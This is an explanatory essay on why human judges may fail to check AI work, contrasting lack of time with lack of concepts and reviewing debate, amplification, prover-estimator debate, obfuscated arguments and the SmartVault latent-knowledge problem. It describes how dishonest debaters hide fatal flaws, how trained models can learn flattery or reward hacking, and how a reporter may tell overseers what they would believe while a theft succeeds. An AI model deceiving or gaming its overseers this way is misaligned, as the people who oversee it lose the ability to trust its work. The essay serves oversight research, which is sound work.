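# Why people may fail to judge AI work: lack of time and lack of concepts

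## Two reasons a person may be unable to judge an AI's work

People judge an AI's work both when it is trained and when it is used. Developers train language models partly on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which outputs the raters prefer, and the developers then adjust the first model until its outputs score well on that prediction. Later, people decide whether to accept what the finished system produces, as when an engineer merges its code or a client signs a contract it drafted. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". Here, "the judge" means the person whose verdict trains the AI or lets its work through.

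Training of this kind rewards whatever scores well. Sometimes that is a perverse outcome, meaning a result that meets the stated goal but that the people who set the goal would reject if they understood it. A common reply is that people will look at the results and notice, and this has some support. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that safety research done by AI could badly mislead the people who rely on it. But they grant that many errors in current models' research are still fairly easy to catch, and that in most fields later experiments, or the behaviour of real systems, expose mistakes that a first review missed.

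But the reply works only if reviewers can tell a good result from one that only looks good. When they can't, training makes the mistake worse. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that unreliable feedback risks rewarding flattery and misleading information. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggest that tired raters may resort to treating longer answers as better, and that the model that predicts their preferences then learns to do the same.

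Shi and colleagues gave human raters 3,957 questions like those overseers face, including whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three raters working without AI help answered 62.5% of them correctly. The researchers chose questions that both people and models tend to get wrong, so the figure doesn't estimate how often reviewers err in general. Still, reviewers who get more than a third of such questions wrong are a weak safeguard.

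### The time barrier and the concept barrier

A person faces the *time barrier* when more time, better tools or AI help would let her judge an output reliably without learning any new concepts. She faces the *concept barrier* when the output depends on ideas she doesn't have, so that she couldn't judge it reliably until she learned them, however much time, software and help she had.

The condition about teaching matters because study also takes time, and without that condition any ignorance could be described as a lack of time. The time barrier covers only the hours a judge needs to apply ideas she already has, and any hours she needs to learn new ideas count under the concept barrier. People disagree about whether this distinction holds up.

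A *learnable concept* is an idea the judge lacks but could acquire by teaching or study. A *closed concept* is one that humans could not acquire however they were taught, and people disagree about whether any exist. A learnable concept may still be hard to put into words. Shah and colleagues note that an AI's reason for an action may rest on a concept that has no succinct description in ordinary language but that experience can teach. Similarly, much of what a wine taster knows cannot be written down for a novice, but the novice may learn it by tasting enough wine.

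Other writers on AI oversight have divided the problem in similar but not identical ways. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) says better oversight is needed because frequent human evaluation is expensive and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate. This differs from the division between lack of time and lack of concepts. One of the survey's examples of complex behaviour is summarising books, and a book summary is hard to check mostly because someone has to read the book. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) comes closer to describing the time barrier. It observes that an evaluator may have all the necessary information in principle, given extensive research and effort, but still be unable to use it in practice.

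Shah and colleagues' ideal is for human feedback on an AI's output to be as good as it would be if the human understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit. Unlimited reflection would remove the time barrier. Understanding all the reasons would take more than time, because some might involve ideas the human has never encountered.

### A program, a blueprint and a chimpanzee

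Suppose an AI writes a program of a million lines, and someone plants a fault in one of them that makes a payment routine round every transfer down and send the remainder to a stranger's account. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) gives a million lines of extremely complicated code as an example of work that people could not reliably supervise, because they could not tell whether it followed the user's intentions or was safe to run. At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read the program once. But she already has the concepts she needs to understand the fault, since she knows what rounding and theft are. She would see what is wrong if she had that year, software that totals the accounts, or an AI that pointed to the line.

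Shah and colleagues describe a legal contract of several thousand pages that works the same way. Expert lawyers would take a very long time to verify the whole text, but they could quickly judge a flaw in a few lines once a second AI had found it. (Confirming that there is no flaw anywhere is harder, since it takes either the full reading or trust in whoever did the searching.)

Suppose a tenth-century householder wants a cooler house. He understands the problem and can judge some solutions, even clever ones such as diverting a stream through the building. But if he were given the blueprint of an air conditioner, he couldn't tell that it was a solution at all, because he doesn't know that compressing a gas heats it, that letting it expand cools it, or that an electric current can turn a motor. Studying the drawing for years, even with clerks to enlarge it and count the parts, would bring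 him no closer to judging it. However, he has the same kind of brain as the engineers who designed the machine, so a teacher could help him learn the concepts, and after enough physics he could say whether the design was sound.

The air conditioner example is common in writing on AI risk. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets it in the thirteenth century to make the point that the design exploits laws of physics the observer does not know about. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets it in the eleventh century and uses it to explain *strong cognitive uncontainability*. An agent has this property, relative to an observer, when it knows facts the observer does not and can use them to form strategies that the observer could not recognise in advance as successful.

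Being unable to judge an AI's work is a stronger condition than being unable to predict it. Anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as it did. Weaker players could not do this, but they could still recognise a checkmate.

The words "in advance" also matter, because once the air conditioner is on, the householder will feel the cold air without knowing any physics. But that checks only the effect he asked for, and he would not understand the significance of a slow refrigerant leak.

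A chimpanzee in front of the same machine may learn that the box blows cold air, and perhaps which button to press. More time will not help it understand how pressure relates to temperature and, as far as anyone can tell, neither will teaching. That concept is closed to the chimpanzee, so the only remedies are to change the chimpanzee or have someone else do the judging. This example illustrates what a closed concept would be like, but it is weak evidence that humans face any, because people have language, writing and mathematics and chimpanzees do not.

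### Facts, skills and mixed cases

People easily confuse a missing concept with a missing fact or skill. A judge lacks a fact when someone could supply it in a sentence she already understands. For example, a reviewer may pass a faulty invoicing program because she does not know that the client's financial year starts in April, which the client could simply tell her. A judge lacks a skill when she knows what to do but cannot do it reliably. She may know what a valid proof is but lose track of the signs in a long piece of algebra. Practice would fix that, and so would software that does the algebra for her. Both gaps belong with the time barrier because help can close them without any new ideas. A judge lacks a concept when the sentence that ought to help does not yet mean anything to her. Telling the householder that the compressor raises the pressure of the refrigerant does not help him,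 because he does not understand what that means.

The literature often fails to separate lack of time from lack of concepts. Arbital's definition refers to facts, although its example requires more than a fact. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied participants who were "missing some crucial skills or knowledge". One of their two tasks limited time by giving participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The other used exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. Participants could get a question wrong because they did not know a date, could not do a calculation or did not understand the subject's concepts. Their scores therefore combine a lack of concepts with other kinds of ignorance.

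Strangeness is also not a sure sign of a concept barrier. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to make "alien mistakes", errors that do not resemble human ones. An AI that builds a test for hidden scheming in another model might name the file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human reviewer might never think to check the file name, but she would understand the error as soon as someone pointed it out. Bowkis and colleagues separately list arguments that might rest on concepts or ontologies alien to people (an ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or an AI uses to model the world). Pointing to the faulty step in such an argument would not be enough for a reviewer to understand the error.

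Most real work involves both barriers, though lack of time currently seems to be the larger one. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They think this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI can produce work that experts cannot understand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes as its chains of actions grow longer.

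A shortage of time can turn into a shortage of concepts. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library, in which using AI impaired their conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code. Reviewers who stop reading AI work because there is too much of it may later lose the ability to read it. A shortage of time can also prevent a reviewer from learning a missing concept, for example when the concept takes three years to learn and the judgement is due within days.

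The comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose also has to deal with both a lack of time and a lack of concepts. In the audit, the staff responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent examiners without AI assistance. They must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the process, but they need to understand the root causes of a model's behaviour only as well as is usual in the industry. Extra reading time would not give them an explanation that nobody has yet found.

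### Oversight with AI help, and where the views part

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from AI. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using such a method in production.

In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. Their disagreement is meant to narrow to one small step, which the judge can check without going through the rest of the argument.

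*Amplification* splits a hard question into parts small enough for a person with AI assistants to answer. The person combines the partial answers, and the result can be used to train an AI on questions too hard for anyone to judge directly.

Such methods could help with the million-line program, but it is much less clear whether they would help the householder. Some people think that, with enough time and assistance, a judge will either learn the missing concept or follow a longer argument that doesn't need it, so the concept barrier reduces to the time barrier. Others think an output can depend on concepts that no amount of argument in the judge's existing vocabulary will supply. People who accept this can still disagree about whether all such concepts are learnable, and about whether the judge needs them, since she might assess the system that produced the output instead.

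These questions bear on whether a perverse outcome could get past every human check. Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism includes both barriers: people cannot mentally check all the possibilities that a more intelligent system examines, and such a system's thoughts do not consist of human concepts. He concludes that people cannot inspect the system's output and determine whether its consequences will be good. If the concept barrier does reduce to the time barrier, there is one less reason to accept that conclusion, and much more depends on how much AI help can increase what a judge can check in the time available.

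## The view that time and assistance are enough

People who think every gap in a judge's ability is ultimately a lack of time can argue that concepts only make arguments shorter. An engineer who says "pressure" could instead describe how hard a gas pushes on each patch of a wall. Her argument would be longer but just as sound. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on experiments with human debaters, describes experts in much this way, as having more sophisticated concepts that let them argue far more compactly than they otherwise could. If that is all a concept does, a judge who lacks it only needs more time to follow a longer argument.

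The theory of computation limits how much longer the argument could be. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules, and a person with a pencil and enough paper could do anything it does. According to the *extended Church-Turing thesis*, a Turing machine can simulate any physical computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, which means that if a device needs T steps, the machine needs no more than some fixed power of T, such as T² or T³. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on debate research, applies the thesis to oversight. Human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, so a human way of doing the same work can be only polynomially slower than the AI's. Anyone who accepts the thesis therefore cannot claim that some AI computations are impossible to break into steps humans can judge.

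The thesis is a conjecture, and large quantum computers would probably break it, since they could factor large numbers far faster than any known method on an ordinary machine. But today's AI runs on ordinary chips, so the exception matters little here. (Whether a person who carried out all the steps would understand what they added up to is a separate question.)

### Checking one step of a long computation

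Even if a version of the AI's work exists that a person could judge, the judge usually doesn't have time to read it. Debate and amplification are meant to lead her to the verdict she would have reached by reading all of it.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a software example. One AI submits a large change to a program, and a second AI claims that a particular function in it returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it line by line. The second AI claims that a library called on one of those lines doesn't behave as the first AI assumed. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. Now the judge only has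 to look up a version number, without reading the rest of the change.

Amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in the same year, works in cycles. A person splits a hard question into parts and answers it with the help of AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to produce the same answer directly. The new model becomes the next assistant, the person can now tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If it goes well, the final model's answer matches what an enormous tree of people would have produced if each had done one small piece of the work. This assumes that such a tree could answer the question, an assumption that Barnes and Christiano call the *factored cognition hypothesis*. Guan and Hou (2026) add in *When Debate Fails* that amplification relies on people to split the questions, which may not work for problems beyond human ability.

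The mathematics of debate is more advanced. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. Computer scientists already knew that a single untrusted machine could convince a weak checker of the answers to the same problems. But that older result requires a complete mathematical definition of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the older result is false when the computation can consult a black box, such as a human judge. The result holds again if two AIs debate each other.

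The 2018 proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. *Doubly-efficient debate*, the subject of the 2023 paper, drops that assumption. One AI, the proposer, writes out the whole computation step by step. Wherever the instructions call for human judgement, it writes down what it predicts a human would answer. The other AI, the critic, points to one step that it claims is wrong. The judge looks only at that step and answers at most one question. The critic wins if the step is wrong. Otherwise the proposer wins, so the critic cannot win when every step is right. One check is enough because a wrong conclusion needs at least one wrong step, and a critic that has gone through the whole transcript can find it.

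For a computation of T steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side needs computing time on the order of T log T, barely more than it takes to do the work once. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human answers needed stays constant as T grows. The human judge takes part only in training. Once the AIs are in use, they still debate, and people trust the proposer's output unless the critic objects.

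The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree with each other or with themselves. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to exclude any study that has a clear methodological flaw. The proposer might predict that three quarters of human raters would call a certain study flawed. If the critic disputes that figure, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with the prediction. The number of answers needed grows with the square of a quantity K, which measures how much the final result can change when raters become slightly more or less likely to give a particular answer. If K stays small, the amount of human time needed is still constant, but if the conclusion is sensitive to every rating, most of the time saving is lost.

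A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that for a computation built from s simple logic gates, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 63 bits for 10¹⁸. If her reading time were the only constraint, the time barrier would hardly matter. But the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and one of them has to write down the value of every gate.

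### The cost of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the proposer can produce a complete transcript that careful people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key requirement and limitation of their 2023 results. The Church-Turing argument suggests that such a transcript always exists, but it doesn't establish which power of T the transcript's length will be.

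Suppose an AI reaches its answer in a million steps, and a version that people can judge takes the cube of that number, 10¹⁸ steps. A machine that writes a billion steps a second would need 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, to write that version. If the slowdown were only a square, the same machine would finish in 17 minutes, and if it were a fourth power, it would need 32 million years. The thesis allows all of these slowdowns because they are polynomial. The 2024 post also concedes that the human version can easily be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. This could happen, for instance, if a model has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data and the only justification a person could follow is as long as the data.

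*Recursive debate* is meant to avoid writing most of the transcript. Suppose each of the million AI steps breaks down into a million simpler steps, and each of those into a million that a person can judge. The proposer first writes only the million AI steps. The critic picks one it thinks is wrong, and the proposer expands only that step into its million parts. The critic picks one of these, the proposer expands it in turn, and the critic picks one of the resulting steps for the judge to check. In total, the proposer writes three million steps, which takes the same machine three milliseconds, instead of 10¹⁸.

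If this worked, the time view would come close to being true in practice as well as in principle. The AI could think in its own shorthand, and only the disputed part would need translating. But the critic has to pick the right step at every level, and it may fail to do so.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano tried debate with people playing the AIs. The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, in front of judges who were weak at physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

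The dishonest side found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters dodged questions, the researchers made both sides state explicit claims and object to them one at a time. Some debaters used an ambiguous word early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The researchers therefore added cross-examination, in which a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement had to say what it meant.

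No change of rules stopped one tactic, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated argument* problem, and as far as they could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They published examples but no figures on how often the tactic succeeded, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the errors. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the tactic exists, but only weak evidence of how often it would beat a capable AI.

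They also give a recipe in formal logic that makes it easier to see why the honest side gets stuck. Say a debater has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false and that neither side can settle. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true. If A is true, only the second claim is false, and if A is false, only the first is. She splits each claim the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle, and has four claims, one of which is false. After twenty rounds she has about a million claims. Each has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the false one, and she has no better idea than her opponent which it is.

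The honest debater knows that F is false and that the argument must therefore contain a mistake, but can't tell the judge where it is. The dishonest debater can say the same about any long honest argument. If the judge checks a few steps at random, she will find them all correct in the honest argument and almost certainly all correct in the dishonest one too. Barnes and Christiano laid out a pair of honest arguments, each of which already contained about 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The widest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was unreasonable to ask.

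An argument can contain a flaw that provably exists but that, as far as anyone knows, is infeasible to find. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. The debater can divide the range of possible factors into intervals and assert that each interval contains none. Quick tests can show that the number is not prime, so at least one of these assertions must be false, but the tests don't reveal the factors. To identify a false assertion, the honest debater would have to factor the number, and much of modern encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They worried more about the physics arguments, which did not look suspicious.

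The honest debater's knowledge is in a form that doesn't suit the argument. The debater's concepts let it answer the original question quickly, but the opponent chooses the subquestions and can pick ones where those concepts don't help. For example, an honest physicist may sense that an approach is needlessly messy but be unable to justify that feeling to a layperson step by step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They thought many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. With debaters of realistic ability, recursion then has no general advantage over writing the argument out in full, so a judge would again need the 32 years to check it. They expected amplification to have the same problem. A person might split a question into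 parts that her assistants can't answer, and she couldn't tell the result from a good answer unless someone checked every branch of the tree.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) replied in *Prover-Estimator Debate* with a method that no longer requires the honest critic to find the flaw. The critic acts as an *estimator* and only has to state how likely each claim is to be true. The other AI, the *prover*, has to show that those probabilities are wrong.

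The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is correct. The prover then breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong and states whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a claim that the judge can settle. The prover earns points when the estimator's probabilities in one round conflict with those it gave in the previous round and the prover correctly named the direction of the error. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimator's next set of probabilities. Later rounds carry more weight, so an estimator that lies for most of the debate still loses heavily when its estimates conflict with the judge's answer or with its own later estimates.

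Under these rules, the prover no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. The estimator gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover selects is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate is off by about 0.01, and the prover earns almost nothing.

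But a dishonest estimator can use the same spread of doubt against a true claim. If a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, the estimator can give each a one-in-ten chance of being false and suppose that exactly one of them is. The conclusion is then certain to be false, although no single estimate is off by more than 0.1. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the 2026 version of the paper, require the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. In the paper's example of a more stable argument, two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth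 of all the studies) would have to be flawed, so ρ = 4.

The main theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate of d rounds, whatever the estimator does, provided the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable. The theorem also shows that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover that answers 60% of the questions correctly can therefore be held to about 60% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest one. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the theorem bounds how much more. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

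How much prover-estimator debate helps depends on the argument. With ten subclaims per round and six rounds, a recursive debate in which the critic picks steps at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in a million attempts. For arguments with ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 4⁶, or about 4,000, debates before training gets a useful signal. For an argument in which every step must be correct, ρ is 10 and the advantage disappears. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the prover has to use only a few subclaims per round.

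An honest prover loses if its only argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as an error on the side of safety, because the protocol cannot tell a true claim with an unstable argument from a false one. It is still a real drawback. The claim that the million-line program has no line that steals from every transfer depends on all million lines, so a line-by-line defence of it is extremely unstable. An honest prover would need overlapping evidence, such as a large set of tests, so that its argument does not depend much on any single test. A test that totals the accounts would be particularly useful, because it catches the theft wherever the line is.

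Barnes praised the formal work when the proposal came out, but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. The theorem stops a dishonest prover from gaining from obfuscation. But Barnes seems right, because the new protocol rejects long honest arguments that depend on nearly every step, including many of the ones that Barnes and Christiano worried about.

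### Tests and an alternative

Proving that a good estimator exists is easier than training one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because it requires the answers that the debate is supposed to discover. The proof shows that a modest-sized estimator with the right behaviour exists, but ordinary training would still have to find one.

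In Guan and Hou's experiments, training did not find one. They used small language models, mainly one with a billion parameters, as prover and estimator, and had them debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages. More capable AI models stood in for the judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters went no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it had access to the passage.

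Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way training adjusts a model, not merely to scale. Their evidence can't clearly separate the two explanations, because the protocol depends on the prover splitting a claim into relevant parts, and larger models might be better at this. They also kept the debates shallow, did not test for obfuscated arguments, and say that their results do not refute the method. Results for simpler forms of debate with AI judges are somewhat better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports less gaming of the judge on mathematics problems, while *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a benefit only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

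Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to debate on other grounds. Debate assumes two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on either condition. Their alternative uses a single untrusted AI and applies when changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the final result. Suppose changing 1% of the answers can never alter the result. An AI would then have to falsify more than 1% of them to fake the result, and a check of 300 random answers would catch it about 95% of the time, however many answers there were. The full protocol is more complicated, because the judge must also be sure that the AI is reporting the right questions and has not altered its transcript.

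Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require this robustness, since human judgement contains errors anyway and a result that depends on a few answers means little. Every method with a single AI needs some condition of this kind. Earlier work that they cite proved that when a result depends on every answer, the judge may have to check every answer. Barnes and Christiano's robust arguments and the stability condition in prover-estimator debate come from the same difficulty. A judge can easily save time when the evidence is redundant, but somebody has to find the hidden detail when everything depends on it.

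### What the judge has to understand at the smallest step

All of these methods are designed to address the time barrier. The 2024 post defines supervision as effective if it creates the same training incentives as unlimited human judgement, which would not give the judge any new concepts.

Suppose that many of the studies in the caffeine review share a statistical flaw that none of the raters has heard of. The proposer correctly predicts that hardly any rater would call these studies flawed, so it includes them. The critic may be able to identify the flaw but gains nothing by objecting, because the raters' answers decide the dispute. The review's conclusion may then be wrong even though the debate has gone exactly as the theorem guarantees. Chen and colleagues suggest making results robust by rephrasing the question or taking a majority vote, but this would correct occasional mistakes, not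 ignorance that all the raters share. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether debate can cope with a judge who answers some questions incorrectly.

A defender of the time view would reply that the steps in this example are too big. If the AIs broke "is this study flawed?" into small enough questions, the raters could answer each one correctly without knowing the name of the flaw. This must often be true, but the recursive version of the theory takes it as a premise. In the 2024 post's model, the AIs can answer some questions to which humans reply "I don't know", and the researchers assume that a program can replace each of these with a longer series of questions that humans can answer. They acknowledge that without some such assumption, there would be no hope of doing anything useful in some cases.

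The Church-Turing argument is the best general reason to accept that premise, but it supports less than it seems to. A neural network's output comes from a very long series of multiplications and additions, any of which a person can check. Suppose a network designed the air conditioner from the previous section, and the tenth-century householder checked all of its arithmetic. He would know that the network produced this blueprint, but not whether the machine would cool his house, because none of the steps he checked was about heat. To judge the design, he needs steps such as "compressing a gas heats it", which he lacks the concepts to understand. A debater could have him squeeze air in a cylinder and feel it grow warm. That might well work, but the debater would then have overcome a concept barrier by teaching him a learnable concept.

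Some knowledge may not break down into such steps. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in hundreds of cases, even if she can't derive it from anything simpler. Barnes and Christiano distinguished what a model knows through step-by-step reasoning from what it has learned by generalising from data. They saw debate as a way to verify the reasoning, but thought developers would need some other reason to trust what a model had learned from data when decisions depended on it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, goes further and claims that debate and amplification can fail even when they work as well as possible.

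## The view that missing concepts are a separate barrier

Christiano doubted that either debate or amplification could be enough on its own. In 2020 he explained why by distinguishing *accessible* from *inaccessible* information. Suppose an AI has learned to predict what Alice will say next. Its developers can check the predictions by listening to her. To predict well, the AI probably needs some internal representation of what Alice is thinking. But nobody can check claims about her thoughts that way, so training can't directly reward the AI for reporting them truthfully.

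Christiano defines information as accessible if people can check it themselves, with the help of other accessible information, or if it comes along with something they can check. As an example of the second route, the simplest model that correctly predicts the next day might be an accurate physical simulation, which would also be right about next month. All other information is inaccessible. Christiano called the second route dicey. It also helps only people who have some reason to trust it, because a correct answer that nobody can check looks the same as a wrong one.

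Information can be inaccessible even when people have the concepts needed to understand it. Everyone knows what it means for Alice to be angry, but people may be unable to follow the AI's grounds for thinking that she is. Christiano compared such grounds to intuition, like a programmer's hunch that some code will be hard to maintain.

He expected amplification to eventually fail on knowledge of this kind, because it would never produce that knowledge, however many people and assistants worked on the question. He did credit it with closing gaps in speed, size, experience and algorithmic sophistication between people and the AIs they train. He still considered it by far the best concrete strategy at the time, and he knew of no other method that made progress on the problem.

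### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a research problem. Their example is a diamond kept in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI does it for her. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage would look good to people.

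But the footage looks just as good if a thief has swapped the diamond for a replica or put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because it might stop working once the AI's plans became sophisticated enough. The owner would also have to keep improving her cameras to keep up with her own security system.

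They wanted to use information the predictor already contains. If it correctly predicts what the camera will show after a thief has tampered with the camera, its computation must somehow reflect the tampering. Roughly, they say that an AI "knows" a fact when some feature of its computation tracks the fact and its predictions are better as a result. They therefore proposed training a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The owner understands that question, so an honest reporter would let her get around the concept barrier and reject a bad plan without learning how the theft worked.

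The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do well in this training.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator would then find the diamond among those points and choose the description that fits. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

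The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the easy cases. When a plan is clever enough to fool people, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes they do.

### An attack that uses unknown physics

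Christiano and colleagues tested ideas for solving this problem with a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train an honest reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that method would produce a dishonest one. One coherent counterexample defeats the proposal, even if it is unlikely. The game can therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that survived all the known counterexamples, and acknowledged that such counterexamples may or may not come up in practice.

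In one round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer's conclusion would get this case wrong, so training would penalise it.

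The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter is right in every training case where the direct translator would be right. So far, the original observer has lacked only time, since she would have found weakness number 9 if she had gone through the whole list.

The breaker then supposes that the vault's AI finds an attack that isn't on the list. The attack uses a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person, and the fact depends on physical principles that people don't understand. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the simulated observer would not, however long she spent on the case, because she lacks the concepts to recognize it.

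### Why AI help with science may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to teach people the physics. AIs could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, so that human understanding keeps pace with what the vault's AI has learned. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", a phrase they use broadly to include reading a book or considering an argument.

The AIs that do the explaining would be dangerous if they were untrustworthy, which debate and amplification are meant to prevent. Christiano and colleagues set aside obfuscated arguments and every other known difficulty with these methods. They assume the methods produce assistants that do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly, but still expect that having AIs explain their work will fail in some cases. By then, Christiano thought the most severe difficulties were the ones that remain even under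 this optimistic assumption.

Their reason is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science", at least for some kinds of knowledge. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, makes a long series of small changes to the network's numbers, each of which slightly improves its predictions. These changes don't have to make sense to anyone, whereas science adds to human knowledge through changes that people understand. Christiano and colleagues see no general reason why the two processes should acquire the same knowledge with the same effort.

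They imagine a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, that might cost far less to train than a model that could break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Biologists might then do best to train large networks that predict well, even if they understand little about how the networks make those predictions.

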